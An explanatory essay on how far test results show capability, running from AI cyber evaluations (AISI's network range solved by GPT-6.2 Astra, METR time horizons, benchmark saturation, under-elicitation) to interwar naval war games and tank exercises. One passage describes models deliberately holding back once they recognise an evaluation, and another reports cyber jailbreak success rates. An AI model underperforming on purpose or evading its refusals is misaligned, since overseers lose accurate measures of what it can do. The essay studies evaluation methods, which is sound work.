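Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a company's head of security gave a 30% chance to each of two claims about GPT-6.2 Astra before it solved the Zero Energy range. The narrow claim is that the model can find its own way through a hardened network that nobody is watching. If that is true, it would solve the range perhaps 95% of the time, and if false, perhaps 5%. The likelihood ratio is 19, so the 30% rises to 89%. The broad claim is that the model can take over this particular company while its staff are on watch. If that is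 true, it would solve the range perhaps 98% of the time. If false, it might still do so 60% of the time, because no staff were defending the range. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the 30% rises only to 41%. Anyone who thinks the result proves the broad claim has to believe that a model that alert staff could stop would rarely have solved the range.

How the models worked also affects the narrow claim. AISI found that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. If they had only run well-known hacking tools in the usual order, a weaker model with a good manual might have done as well. Their methods, together with GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, make it unlikely that an easy test explains the results.

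AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capability. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of an attack from a high-level goal, except that the router error let the models skip the start.

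The safeguards affect who can use the capabilities that rating covers. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, and a determined person can keep trying.

The NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that urged organizations to reassess their risks. That advice does not depend on the broad claim. Many organizations have weaker defences than Zero Energy and nobody watching the network at night, so attacking them may be easier than the test was.

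### Steady progress and a sudden pass

Part of the apparent leap from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to the Astra models' perfect scores comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps in a row to carry out an attack. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish the attack in about 3% of runs (0.90³²). If it improves to 99%, it will finish in about 72% of them. Someone who saw only the final results would think the model had gone from useless to dangerous, even though it could already do most of the steps.

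Another test of GPT-6 Astra gave credit for partial success. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to evaluate the model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%). Astra solved more than twice as many, but Sol's score was already well above zero, and Sol had come close to completing the whole attack on The Last Ones.

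Defenders still have good reason to care about the all-or-nothing result, because an attacker who gets through most of a network and then stops has often done little harm. The danger may therefore rise as suddenly as the score. But a government that also tracked the intermediate steps would get more warning than one that watched only the final result.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

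METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that have clear instructions and a result that a program can usually check. Some take a person less than a minute and others take many hours. METR pays people with the relevant skills to attempt the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It estimates the length of some tasks for which it has no human timing. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases.

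METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to a simple rule about odds:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)ᵏ

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. With a horizon of 8 hours and k equal to 1, the curve gives these values:

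| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is 8 hours and its 80% horizon is 2 hours, so it can look four times as capable if a newspaper quotes the first figure instead of the second. Both figures measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes. An 8-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of an employee's daily work, because METR's tasks do not require knowledge of a particular company, its customers or its old code.

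The estimate becomes noisy when a model can do nearly all the tasks. Suppose METR had 100 tasks that take a person one hour and only 6 that take 64 hours, and wanted to know whether a model's horizon was 16 or 32 hours. With k still equal to 1, the model would solve on average 94 of the short tasks if its horizon was 16 hours and 97 if it was 32, a difference that three faulty tasks could hide. It would solve on average 1.2 of the long tasks with a 16-hour horizon and 2 with a 32-hour horizon, so a single lucky run could double the estimate.

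In February 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest it had published, was very noisy because METR's test tasks were nearly saturated. More long tasks would help, but a skilled person needs days to check and time each one. Many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend in time horizons, whose newest points are usually the least certain.

### Saturated tests

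METR's difficulty is a mild form of saturation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the blog of the technology company noze, OpenAI had also rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months because the original no longer separated models, and Astra scored 39.0% on the new version.

The new flaws may be harder. The model may also have learned about the older ones during training, since people publish descriptions of flaws and often working attacks too, in which case the 100% score partly measured memory. The two explanations imply different performance against a flaw that nobody has written about, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine which is right.

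A score of 100% is evidence that a model can exploit known flaws, but finding out how much further it can go takes a harder test. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it on their first attempt, so the range now separates them only by time and cost. If testers start building the next range only after models solve the current one, they will spend months without a test that can measure the newest models.

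Saturation can also make progress look slower than it is. If a benchmark has a few wrong answers in its scoring key, the best models may all level off at about 97%, and their scores will stop rising even if the models are still improving.

### One good run or every run

Most benchmark scores describe a model's typical performance or its best, called its ceiling, but some users need to know its worst, called its floor. Suppose a model scores 97% on a set of easy questions when testers ask each one once, but 86% when they ask each one five times and count it only if every answer is right.

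The drop from about 97% to 86% means that many errors were inconsistent, with a model getting a question right once and wrong the next time. If a model always failed the same few questions and always got the rest right, repeating them would leave the score at about 97%. If the errors were completely random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵).

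Results on ranges vary a good deal from run to run. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run and 11 in its worst, with an average of 15.6, according to Bowley. A reader who saw only the best run would have thought Opus 4.6 as capable as Mythos Preview is on average.

Whether a model's best performance or its reliability matters more depends on what happens after a failure. A criminal who can try again for a few hundred dollars needs only one success, so the model's best performance is a better guide to that danger. A hospital or a bank needs the model to be right every time, which is one reason that good test scores have been a poor guide to AI performance in real work. A company that correctly calls its model unreliable can therefore still be wrong to conclude that it is not dangerous.

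### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Testers can also make a model look less able than it is. They may write poor prompts, give it clumsy tools, stop it too soon or leave on safeguards that make it refuse. Researchers call this under-elicitation. AISI switched the safeguards off partly because it might otherwise have recorded a refusal as an inability to hack.

The token budget can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, at least half would have ended before the model succeeded, and its score would have fallen from 100% to 50% or less. AISI noted that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its result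 is also a minimum.

Tuning also affects comparisons between models. AISI acknowledged that its tests may slightly understate the capabilities of open models, whose files anyone can download, because it had not tuned the tests for them, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A difference between two models' scores may therefore partly reflect how much work the testers put into each.

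Under-elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full ability, makes a failed test weaker evidence than a passed one. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it fails 95% of the time. With good tools and a large budget, a model with the ability might fail only 5% of the time, so a failure would lower the tester's estimate that the model has it from 50% to 5%. With poor tools, a model with the ability might fail half the time, and a failure would lower the estimate only to 34%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore good evidence of what Sol could do as AISI ran it, but weaker evidence that it couldn't have succeeded with more help.

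Models can also hold back on purpose, which is more likely if they can recognize a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, and models now often consider, in their written reasoning, that they may be in an evaluation. This undermines tests of conduct more than it undermines a pass on a hacking test, because a model that cannot break into a network cannot fake a break-in, provided the testers make sure it did not get the answer some other way. A failed test is harder to interpret. Testers can rerun it with more time, better tools and hints, and if the model still fails, they have better reason to think it lacks the ability, though not proof that it was trying.

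## War games and fleet exercises: the aircraft carrier

War games and fleet exercises add an opponent who chooses what to do. The *Ostfriesland* had no crew to fight back, and nobody was defending the Zero Energy network when the Astra models broke in. The US Navy used both war games and fleet exercises between the world wars. Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought battles with model ships under written rules, and the fleet fought mock battles at sea in the 21 Fleet Problems of 1923 to 1940. In both, umpires ruled on hits and sinkings.

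War games and fleet exercises mattered most for the aircraft carrier, because the Navy had to decide what carriers were for before it had a good one. *Langley*, a converted coal ship that joined the fleet in 1922, was slow and experimental. The first large, fast carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, didn't enter service until the end of 1927.

### How the Newport games worked

Students at the college played strategic games on charts and tactical games on a large floor with model ships. The staff gave each model the speed, strength and gun power of a real ship, as far as the Navy knew them, and revised the figures as information came in. Most games set the United States (Blue) against Japan (Orange). Others used Britain (Red), whose navy the Americans treated as the standard to beat. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", which usually followed the Navy's actual plan for a war with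 Japan.

*Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution online discussion among historians of the games, describes a 110-page rule book from 1923 that covered gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines, aircraft and communications. In the 1930s the umpires could spend 57 minutes working out the results of three minutes of battle. Students commanded both sides, so the officer playing Japan had the freedom and the incentive to wreck the American plan.

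Norman Friedman, who copied most of the surviving records, argues that the games served the Navy as a laboratory as well as a school. According to his *Winning a Future War* (2017), the staff used results from the fleet's exercises to correct the games' rules, and officers used results from the games to design the next exercises. The corrections mattered because students who played well under wrong rules would still learn the wrong lessons.

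The staff deliberately made some rules unrealistic, reducing the limitations of existing aircraft to see what a few years of engineering might bring. Many officers in the fleet thought the results artificial or even rigged. Admiral Sims, the college's president, gave them some reason for suspicion. He used game results to argue that the United States had got a bad deal in the Washington treaty, but he had credited British guns with more power than they had. Friedman told the Hoover audience that the American fleet did rather better with the correct figures.

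### Pulses, numbers and the first strike

According to van Tol, war game players learned in the early 1920s that a carrier's striking power comes in pulses, that the number of aircraft in the air matters most, that striking first is an advantage, and that the enemy's carriers should be the first target.

A battleship can keep firing for hours, but a carrier attacks in pulses. It launches its aircraft together, then has little to attack with until they have returned, landed, refueled and rearmed.

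A mathematical rule called the square law explains why the number of aircraft in the air matters so much. It applies when everyone on each side can shoot at anyone on the other, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the law during the First World War, and the American admiral Bradley Fiske had earlier worked out a similar method for battleship gunfire.

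Take 50 fighters against 30 equally good ones. In a short moment, let each fighter destroy a tiny fraction k of an enemy fighter. The 50 then lose 30k and the 30 lose 50k. The square of the larger number falls by about 2 × 50 × 30k, or 3,000k, and the square of the smaller number falls by 2 × 30 × 50k, which is also 3,000k. Since both squares always fall by the same amount, the difference between them never changes:

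50² − 30² = 2,500 − 900 = 1,600 = 40²

The larger side destroys all 30 opposing fighters, loses about 10 of its own, and has about 40 left. The same formula also applies when a side has more aircraft but cannot get them all into the air at once.

| 50 fighters meet | Who wins | Fighters left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The 50 | 40 |
| 30, and later another 30 | The 50 | 26 |
| 60 at once | The 60 | 33 |

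Under Lanchester's square law, 60 fighters beat 50 if they arrive together but lose if they arrive in two groups of 30. A carrier that has 60 aircraft but can keep only 30 in the air is therefore much weaker than one that can fly all 60 at once. Real air fights follow the law only roughly, because pilots lose sight of each other and some never find a target.

Striking first is valuable because a carrier with a hole in its flight deck cannot launch or land aircraft, even if the ship is in no danger of sinking. If each bomber has a hypothetical 10% chance of hitting the deck, 10 bombers have a 65% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 30 bombers have a 96% chance. When two equal carriers fight, the one that finds its opponent first will probably disable the opponent's flight deck before the opponent can strike back.

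In one tactical game from 1925, which Horwood and Price reconstruct from the college's files, players worked this out but also drew a doubtful lesson from it. Red and Blue had about the same number of aircraft, but Blue's flew from two large carriers and Red's from six small ones. When the umpires stopped the game after 87 moves, bombs had put both of Blue's flight decks out of action, while all six of Red's carriers were still working. No carrier had sunk, because the aircraft of the time could not carry heavy enough bombs. Red used its control of the air mainly to correct the aim of its battleships, which were winning.

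The staff concluded that many small carriers were better than two large ones and advised the Navy to build more of them. They were right that six decks are harder to knock out than two. But the real *Ranger*, designed as a small carrier, turned out to be too small to operate the torpedo planes that flew from *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

Other results from the games proved more accurate. Flight decks failed so often that the Navy looked for decks that crews could repair at sea. Friedman credits these decks with keeping American carriers in action in 1942 and 1943. Players also lost aircraft at a very high rate, and before the war the Navy set up programmes to train enough pilots to replace such losses.

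### Reeves and *Langley*

Captain Joseph Reeves ran the tactics department at Newport. In 1925 Moffett, the head of the Navy's aviation bureau, sent him to the carrier *Langley* to test the ideas from the war games on a real deck.

*Langley* then operated aircraft very slowly. According to Naval Gazing (2025), each aircraft had to go below on the ship's only lift before the next could land. In the Fleet Problem of March 1925, a few months before Reeves arrived, the fleet sent the ship a "well done" for launching ten aircraft in 13 minutes.

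Reeves had the crew push each aircraft forward to the bow as soon as it landed and raise a wire barrier behind the parked aircraft. The barrier protected them if the next plane missed the wires meant to stop it. After the last landing, the crew moved all the aircraft back to the stern, ready to take off again.

Faster landings let more aircraft fly together and fly further, because the last pilots to land could save less fuel for the wait. For example, if each landing takes four minutes, 24 aircraft need more than an hour and a half to come aboard. If each takes one minute, they need 24 minutes. As of 1925, *Langley* had never used more than ten aircraft at a time, but by January 1929 she had an air group of 24.

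Some of the more experienced aviators thought the new methods dangerous. The Navy's historians credit Reeves with an excellent safety record, although van Tol writes that Moffett knowingly accepted a good deal of aircraft damage in peacetime to find out what the planes could do. The methods became the basis of all American carrier flying.

### Exercises with imaginary carriers

The first Fleet Problem, in February 1923, had no carriers, so two battleships stood in for them. One, *Oklahoma*, catapulted a seaplane ahead as a scout. The next morning a single aircraft, representing a whole air group, flew to the Panama Canal without being seen and dropped ten miniature bombs on the Gatun Spillway. MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games* describes the spillway as "theoretically" destroyed.

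That result is almost no evidence about whether carriers could destroy the canal (the likelihood ratio is near 1). One small aircraft can slip past defenders who would have noticed fifty, and the exercise provided no evidence about bombs. The observers drew a more sensible conclusion, that the canal's air defences were weak and the Navy should hurry to finish its carriers. In a joint exercise in 1927, single aircraft again represented whole formations in attacks on the canal's Miraflores Locks, and the Navy's own historian did not consider this exercise an effective test.

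### Fleet Problem IX

The ninth Fleet Problem, in January 1929, was the first to include *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The Black fleet, under Admiral William Pratt, had *Saratoga* and the task of putting the Panama Canal out of action. The Blue fleet defended it with *Lexington*, naval patrol planes and the Army's aircraft and troops ashore. *Langley* was under repair, so Black used a small ship, *Aroostook*, in her place, with one amphibious aircraft representing *Langley*'s 24 planes.

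Pratt meant to send his striking force on a wide detour towards the Galápagos Islands and attack from an unexpected direction, but the budget did not cover enough fuel for all the destroyers to go. Reeves, now a rear admiral commanding Pratt's aircraft, proposed taking only *Saratoga* and one cruiser, *Omaha*, and making the final run at high speed. The Navy's first trial of an independent carrier force took this form partly because the fuel budget was too small.

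On 25 January *Lexington* launched an attack on Black's battleships after a report gave the wrong position for them. The battleships were 15 miles away in a heavy squall, and when they came out of it they opened fire on her at close range. In a real battle she would almost certainly have sunk. The umpires ruled her damaged and limited her to 18 knots, because Blue would otherwise have had no carrier for the rest of the exercise.

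*Saratoga*, meanwhile, ran into the edge of Blue's patrol line. She "sank" a destroyer, which had already reported her position, and then the cruiser *Detroit*. The umpires had *Detroit* change sides and escort *Saratoga* in place of *Omaha*, which was short of fuel. *Detroit* broke the rules by continuing to report to Blue. Blue's commander ordered *Lexington* to give chase, but at 18 knots she could not catch up during the night.

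According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the carrier *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft at 5:48 a.m. on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal. They reached two sets of locks at about 7:00 and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed and the canal unusable. Black lost no aircraft to the enemy, though several ran low on fuel, landed and surrendered.

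*Aroostook*'s one aircraft flew to the other end of the canal and bombed it unopposed. Blue's commander had not told the Army or the local air station that it represented 24 aircraft. The pilot then landed and told the astonished garrison what he had done.

After her aircraft had left, in fog and following a navigational mistake, *Saratoga* met Blue battleships instead of her own, and they "sank" her. A Blue submarine then fired torpedoes at her from 1,200 yards. *Lexington*, by then no longer under a speed limit, sent aircraft that caught *Saratoga* while she was landing her own planes. The umpires still let *Saratoga* continue in the exercise. The next morning, Blue torpedo plane crews bombed a carrier and later learned that she was their own *Lexington*.

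Each ruling kept the exercise going, and several of them changed what it could teach.

| Umpires' ruling | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Seventy aircraft destroyed the locks | The aircraft really did arrive; the damage came from the umpires' judgment of what bombs would do |
| *Lexington* was damaged, not sunk | Blue kept an air force that it would have lost two days before the exercise ended, and carriers looked harder to kill |
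| *Detroit*, already sunk, could escort the enemy | Blue received reports that a sunken ship could not have sent |
| *Saratoga* was sunk but stayed in play | Losing a carrier cost Black nothing in the later phases |

Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, devoted half of his report to aviation and worried that the commanders had put the carriers, especially *Saratoga*, in great danger. Pratt answered that such a decisive result justified risking the carrier, and even losing her. They agreed on what had happened, but Pratt was weighing one ship against the Panama Canal, while Wiley had to think about a navy that had only two such ships.

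The exercise was strong evidence that a carrier could launch a large strike before dawn, find a target 140 miles away and arrive without warning. That would have been very hard to fake, and few people could have been sure of it beforehand. The exercise was also good evidence that a carrier within 140 miles of the enemy, almost alone, would not survive the day. It was almost no evidence that 1929 bombs could wreck a concrete lock, because the umpires would have had to make the same sort of ruling whether or not they could.

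### The 1930s and the Pearl Harbor legend

Later exercises showed both the striking power of carriers and their vulnerability. In March 1930, two fleets searched for each other in the Caribbean for four days. On the fifth, *Lexington*'s aircraft found *Saratoga* and damaged her flight deck in a simulated attack. A second attack put her out of action before she could launch aircraft from the usable part of the deck. *Lexington*'s aircraft then disabled *Langley*'s flight deck too. MacDonald's *Last of the Fleet Problems* records the conclusion that air power could suddenly and completely reverse an engagement.

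The commanders still disagreed about how to use carriers. In 1937 the officer in charge of Black's aircraft argued that a carrier tied to the slow battle fleet was certain to be destroyed, but his superior kept the carriers with the main body. Both men were trying to protect a vulnerable ship, the first by letting it move freely and the second by keeping it near other ships' guns.

The most famous exercise of the decade was Grand Joint Exercise 4, in which the Army defended Hawaii against the Navy. At dawn on Sunday 7 February 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell sent about 150 aircraft from *Lexington* and *Saratoga* against Oahu and surprised the defenders. In popular versions, he also sank the battleships in Pearl Harbor, his superiors suppressed the result and the Japanese copied his plan in 1941.

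The battleships could not have been Yarnell's targets in the 1932 exercise, because they belonged to the attacking fleet. The Navy did not base its battle fleet in Hawaii until 1940. The umpires were also less impressed than the legend suggests. Later accounts quote them as doubting that carriers could attack Oahu against strong air defences without risking serious damage and heavy losses. The exercise's resemblance to the Japanese attack nine years later does not show that the Japanese copied it, because a dawn strike from the sea is an obvious way to attack an island.

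In 1938 *Saratoga* launched another surprise attack on Oahu after Yarnell's, and MacDonald names this one as the forerunner of December 1941. Its targets were airfields, the fleet air base and a radio station, so it too rehearsed only part of the Japanese attack. The two raids and the 1929 strike on Panama made it hard to deny that carriers could reach a base unseen. But they were not three independent pieces of evidence, because the defenders had no radar in any of them.

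### The British and Japanese navies

The Royal Navy started well ahead of the Americans in carriers but had much less opportunity to question its ideas about them. Most of the officers who had experimented with carrier strikes in the First World War had moved to the Royal Air Force, which also took control of the Navy's aircraft. Van Tol writes that those who stayed were keen on aviation, but for a fixed purpose. Aircraft would find the enemy fleet and slow it down, and spotters in the air would then direct the battleships' guns.

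The British had no equivalent of Newport where a junior officer could beat that plan. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman describes the Royal Naval College's staff course of the 1930s as consisting of lectures and papers, with one lecture on naval aviation and a single game at the end. The British also could not easily try flying large numbers of aircraft from their small early carriers. By 1941, according to Edwards, who has written a history of American carrier doctrine, the Royal Navy had 1,430 tons of carrier for every aircraft, compared with 537 tons in the US Navy.

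Some of that weight was armour, which made sense for ships that would have to face land-based bombers in the Mediterranean. A few aircraft could also do a lot of damage to ships that were not expecting them. In November 1940 about 20 British torpedo planes and bombers from one carrier disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. But that was one strike on anchored ships. By the square law, small air groups are at the greatest disadvantage when they fight large ones in the air.

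The Japanese Navy learned to mass its aircraft during the war in China, which began in 1937. In 1941 it put its carriers under one command, and six of them sent 183 aircraft to Pearl Harbor in the first wave and 171 in the second. No US Navy exercise had assembled a comparable force. For defence, however, the Japanese relied on speed and on striking first. In June 1942 the Americans had read enough Japanese signals to be waiting at Midway, and all four carriers in the main Japanese force sank.

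A well-known story partly blames a war game for Japan's defeat at Midway. Early in May 1942, the Japanese staff rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In the game, American aircraft from the island attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, threw dice and ruled that the Americans had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was directing the games, cut the hits to three, which sank only *Kaga*, and *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game.

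The source is a history of the battle that Okumiya wrote after the war with Mitsuo Fuchida, another naval airman. Okumiya was describing an episode in which he had been right, and later historians have found Fuchida unreliable on other parts of the battle. The ruling is also easier to defend than it sounds. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway did not hit any Japanese carriers, and the damage came from American carrier aircraft. Bringing *Kaga* back so that officers could practise the next operation was the same kind of decision as sparing *Lexington* in 1929.

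The staff should have worried, whatever the dice showed, because their carriers had been caught with their aircraft away, which is when a carrier is weakest. A single throw could not show how often that would end badly. Wiley wrote at length about the danger to *Saratoga* even though the umpires had let her sail on. If the story is true, Ugaki's failure was letting the next phase begin without a similar discussion.

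Friedman offers a broader explanation. In Newport's games the opponent was free to do as much damage as he could, whereas the Japanese played out their own plan and then asked whether anything could go wrong. An umpire's bad ruling does much less harm when the opponent can try again.

### What the exercises overrated, and what Newport stopped playing

American exercises also produced false alarms. In 1932 aircraft found and "sank" four of the five submarines scouting for one side, and the submarine captains reported that they were vulnerable. But in World War II, American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost. The exercise had tested submarines scouting for a fleet in an area full of aircraft, whereas in the war the Navy mostly used them far away, against merchant ships.

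The games at Newport did not correct the error. Friedman notes that the students never played a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade, partly because they assumed Britain would be neutral and American submarines might sink British ships. A few smaller games suggested that submarines would not last long unless they could fire without warning.

Umpires could also be too generous to aircraft. After the 1934 Fleet Problem, the commander-in-chief said that at least three-quarters of carrier aircraft should be able to carry 500- or 1,000-pound bombs, because those with 100-pound bombs were of little use against a properly armed enemy. The exercises also repeatedly showed that carriers were poorly defended, as officers who doubted them had argued. Edwards concludes that these officers were right about the weakness, which lessened only when radar could direct the carrier's fighters.

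Cost also biases exercises at sea. Fuel is too expensive to risk the two fleets missing each other, so the organizers make sure that they meet. In one Newport game of the mid-1930s, the Japanese side spent weeks looking for an American fleet that had slipped away to the north. Such a search was more realistic for the Pacific than a guaranteed meeting, but it would have been absurdly expensive with real ships.

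The college was at its most influential shortly before its influence declined. Captain Wilbur Van Auken, who evaluated the 1933 Big Game, pointed out that Blue had won its battle but that most of its battleships had underwater damage and nowhere to repair it. He expected them to sink at anchor in the Philippines while the Japanese ships went home to their dockyards. The Chief of Naval Operations changed the war plan from a dash across the Pacific to an advance from island to island, which is how the Navy fought the war.

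In 1934 the Navy moved the Naval War College from the office of the Chief of Naval Operations into its education system and largely stopped asking its advice on new ships. Friedman does not know why. The timing was unfortunate because the Navy next needed to work out how to use several carriers together. Van Tol found no record that the college studied this in the 1930s, which he finds puzzling because Reeves commanded the whole fleet in the middle of the decade and could presumably have ordered such games. Naval treaties kept the fleet from trying this with real ships, but the college could still have studied it in war games.

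The Naval War College still taught naval aviation. In September 1937 it issued students *The Employment of Aviation in Naval Warfare* (1937), a restricted pamphlet that they could keep. Officers such as Raymond Spruance, who had never trained as an aviator, learned enough from the games to command carriers at Midway. But the navy developed multi-carrier tactics only during the war, and its 1939–40 building programme still favoured battleships.

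The Newport war games prepared officers for the war with Japan less fully than Admiral Chester Nimitz claimed in 1960. Nimitz, who had been a student at Newport in the early 1920s and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, said the games had left nothing in that war to surprise him except the suicide attacks near its end. His remark has become the standard tribute to the games, but he was looking back on a victory. The players did not know how good Japanese torpedoes were, and their rules left out lucky hits, so no ship in the games could have blown up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941.

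## Army manoeuvres and map exercises: the tank

Umpires in a Fleet Problem had a limited number of ships to rule on. An army exercise broke up into hundreds of small fights, so its umpires needed written rules that a junior officer could apply in the field within minutes. These rules set numbers for things nobody had measured, such as how many tanks one gun would stop. A wrong number favours the same side in every fight, whereas an umpire's bad guesses may favour different sides at different times.

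Armies disagreed about whether tanks could break through a defended front and then wreck the army behind it if they moved at their own pace, with infantry and guns in vehicles to keep up.

### Britain, 1927 to 1934

In April 1927 Viscount Sandon asked the Secretary of State for War whether he still meant to form an experimental mechanized brigade under an officer experienced in that field. Hansard (1927) records the reply that nothing had changed, and that the force would come under Colonel Collins at Tidworth, near Salisbury Plain, on 1 May. Collins was an infantryman, and J. F. C. Fuller, the Army's best-known writer on tanks, had turned the post down.

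*Experiments* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1927) printed the War Office's list of units, which included a tank battalion, a company of armoured cars, artillery, engineers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. The units trained together from August, and in September the umpires judged that they had beaten a larger force of ordinary infantry and cavalry.

The exercise was good evidence that a mixed force in vehicles could reach a position before opponents on foot or horseback, because the vehicles actually made the journey. It was weak evidence about the fighting that would follow, since the British infantry of 1927 had no anti-tank gun of its own.

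General George Milne, the head of the Army, broke up the force at the end of 1928. He argued that it had learned what it could from its existing vehicles and that the rest of the Army needed vehicles too, though the popular story treats the decision as a victory for the cavalry. The War Office put many of the force's lessons into a manual in 1929, and the tank battalions came together again as a brigade in 1931.

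By 1934 this Tank Brigade, under Brigadier Percy Hobart, was practising long raids. *Tanks Come Home*, a newspaper account of its ninth exercise, describes the longest move the brigade had tried, most of it in the dark. The reporter wondered how the sight would have affected infantry, and argued that "speed multiplies moral effect". Umpires had no good way to score fear, so their rulings probably understated the effect of a surprise tank attack.

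In September the Army combined the brigade with infantry in lorries, under Brigadier George Lindsay, and ordered the force to raid behind an infantry division and then withdraw. General John Burnett-Stuart, who designed the exercise, believed that the tanks' successes had discouraged the infantry and cavalry. He gave the raiders a hard task with little choice of route or timing. Umpires' rulings on air attacks and blocked roads also slowed them, and the raid failed.

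Basil Liddell Hart, the military journalist who championed tanks, blamed how the exercise was set up. Later historians, including J. P. Harris, also blame the raiders, because Lindsay and Hobart disagreed about the plan. Both explanations can be true, and a single exercise could not show how much each factor contributed.

McCue (2005) warns in *Wotan's Workshop*, a study of military experiments before the Second World War, that organizers often confuse a fair test with a fair fight. Burnett-Stuart's handicaps made the fight more even, but they were a poor test of the mechanized force because a strong force and a weak one might both have failed under them.

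The Army still saw a use for tanks. In September 1935, according to the United Press Association's *Mechanised Units*, the Army Council was working towards mobile divisions of tanks, mechanized cavalry and artillery. It also planned to give each new infantry division a tank battalion to support its assaults. Lindsay, who had argued for years for a permanent mixed force, never commanded a mixed force again.

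### German and French study of the last war

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks, so its officers began with written studies. After the armistice General Hans von Seeckt set up 57 committees to study the war. In four questions quoted by Murray, he asked what situations had arisen that nobody had considered before the war, how well prewar views had dealt with them, what guidelines had come out of the use of new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved. With the second question, he invited officers to say that their own army had been wrong.

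In January 1922, Seeckt approved of how a trial of motorized troops in the Harz mountains had been run, but wrote that much remained unclear about the tactical use of vehicles. He sent the report to all staffs for lectures and study. By 1928 German soldiers were training with mock tanks of wood, canvas and cardboard. These let officers practise moving with tanks before they had any, but could not show what a real tank would survive.

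Murray contrasts this with the French Army, whose senior commanders used exercises to confirm what they already believed. He reports that in 1936 General Maurice Gamelin, the army's commander, ordered that no article or book be published without the high command's approval. One officer remembered that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940".

This contrast is partly hindsight, because we know that Germany won in 1940. Murray adds that the Germans ignored the strategic lessons of the First World War and repeated nearly every strategic mistake in the Second. Seeckt had asked his committees about fighting battles, and they were honest on that subject.

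French planning for tanks rested on a calculation much like an umpire's rule. Gabel (1985) explains in *Seek, Strike, and Destroy* that a French infantry division had 58 anti-tank guns, or about ten per kilometre of front. The French calculated that these could stop 50 tanks per kilometre, or five per gun. In May 1940 the Germans sent up to 100 tanks per kilometre against selected points. Even if every French gun had stopped five, up to half the tanks would have got through.

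The Germans could do this without having more tanks than the French. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, counts 2,439 German tanks in the west and almost as many French ones. Gabel counts about 2,200 German tanks and 3,000 Allied ones. On either count, the Germans got their local advantage by massing their tanks while the French spread theirs along the front.

### The Ardennes on the map

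General André-Gaston Prételat was to command the French Second Army in a war. Its sector included Sedan, on the river Meuse behind the wooded hills of the Ardennes. In 1938 he ran a map exercise in which the German side attacked through these hills. Staff officers moved units across a map and worked out times and losses. He concluded that the Germans could reach the Meuse in 60 hours and cross it within another day.

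The Germans crossed the frontier at about half past five in the morning on 10 May 1940. Their leading troops reached the Meuse near Sedan some 57 hours later and crossed it on the afternoon of 13 May, about 82 hours after the start. Prételat's figures add up to 84. The match is this close partly by luck, since no map exercise could have predicted the enormous traffic jams behind the leading German tanks. But he was right that the defenders would have days rather than weeks.

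Critics accused Prételat of pessimism. In December 1938 he pointed out weaknesses in the fortifications of his sector, and the following April he planned improvements, but work had scarcely begun when war broke out. A bad result in the exercise strengthened his case for more fortification, so a sceptic could fairly have discounted it a little. Having somebody else run the exercise again would have addressed that doubt.

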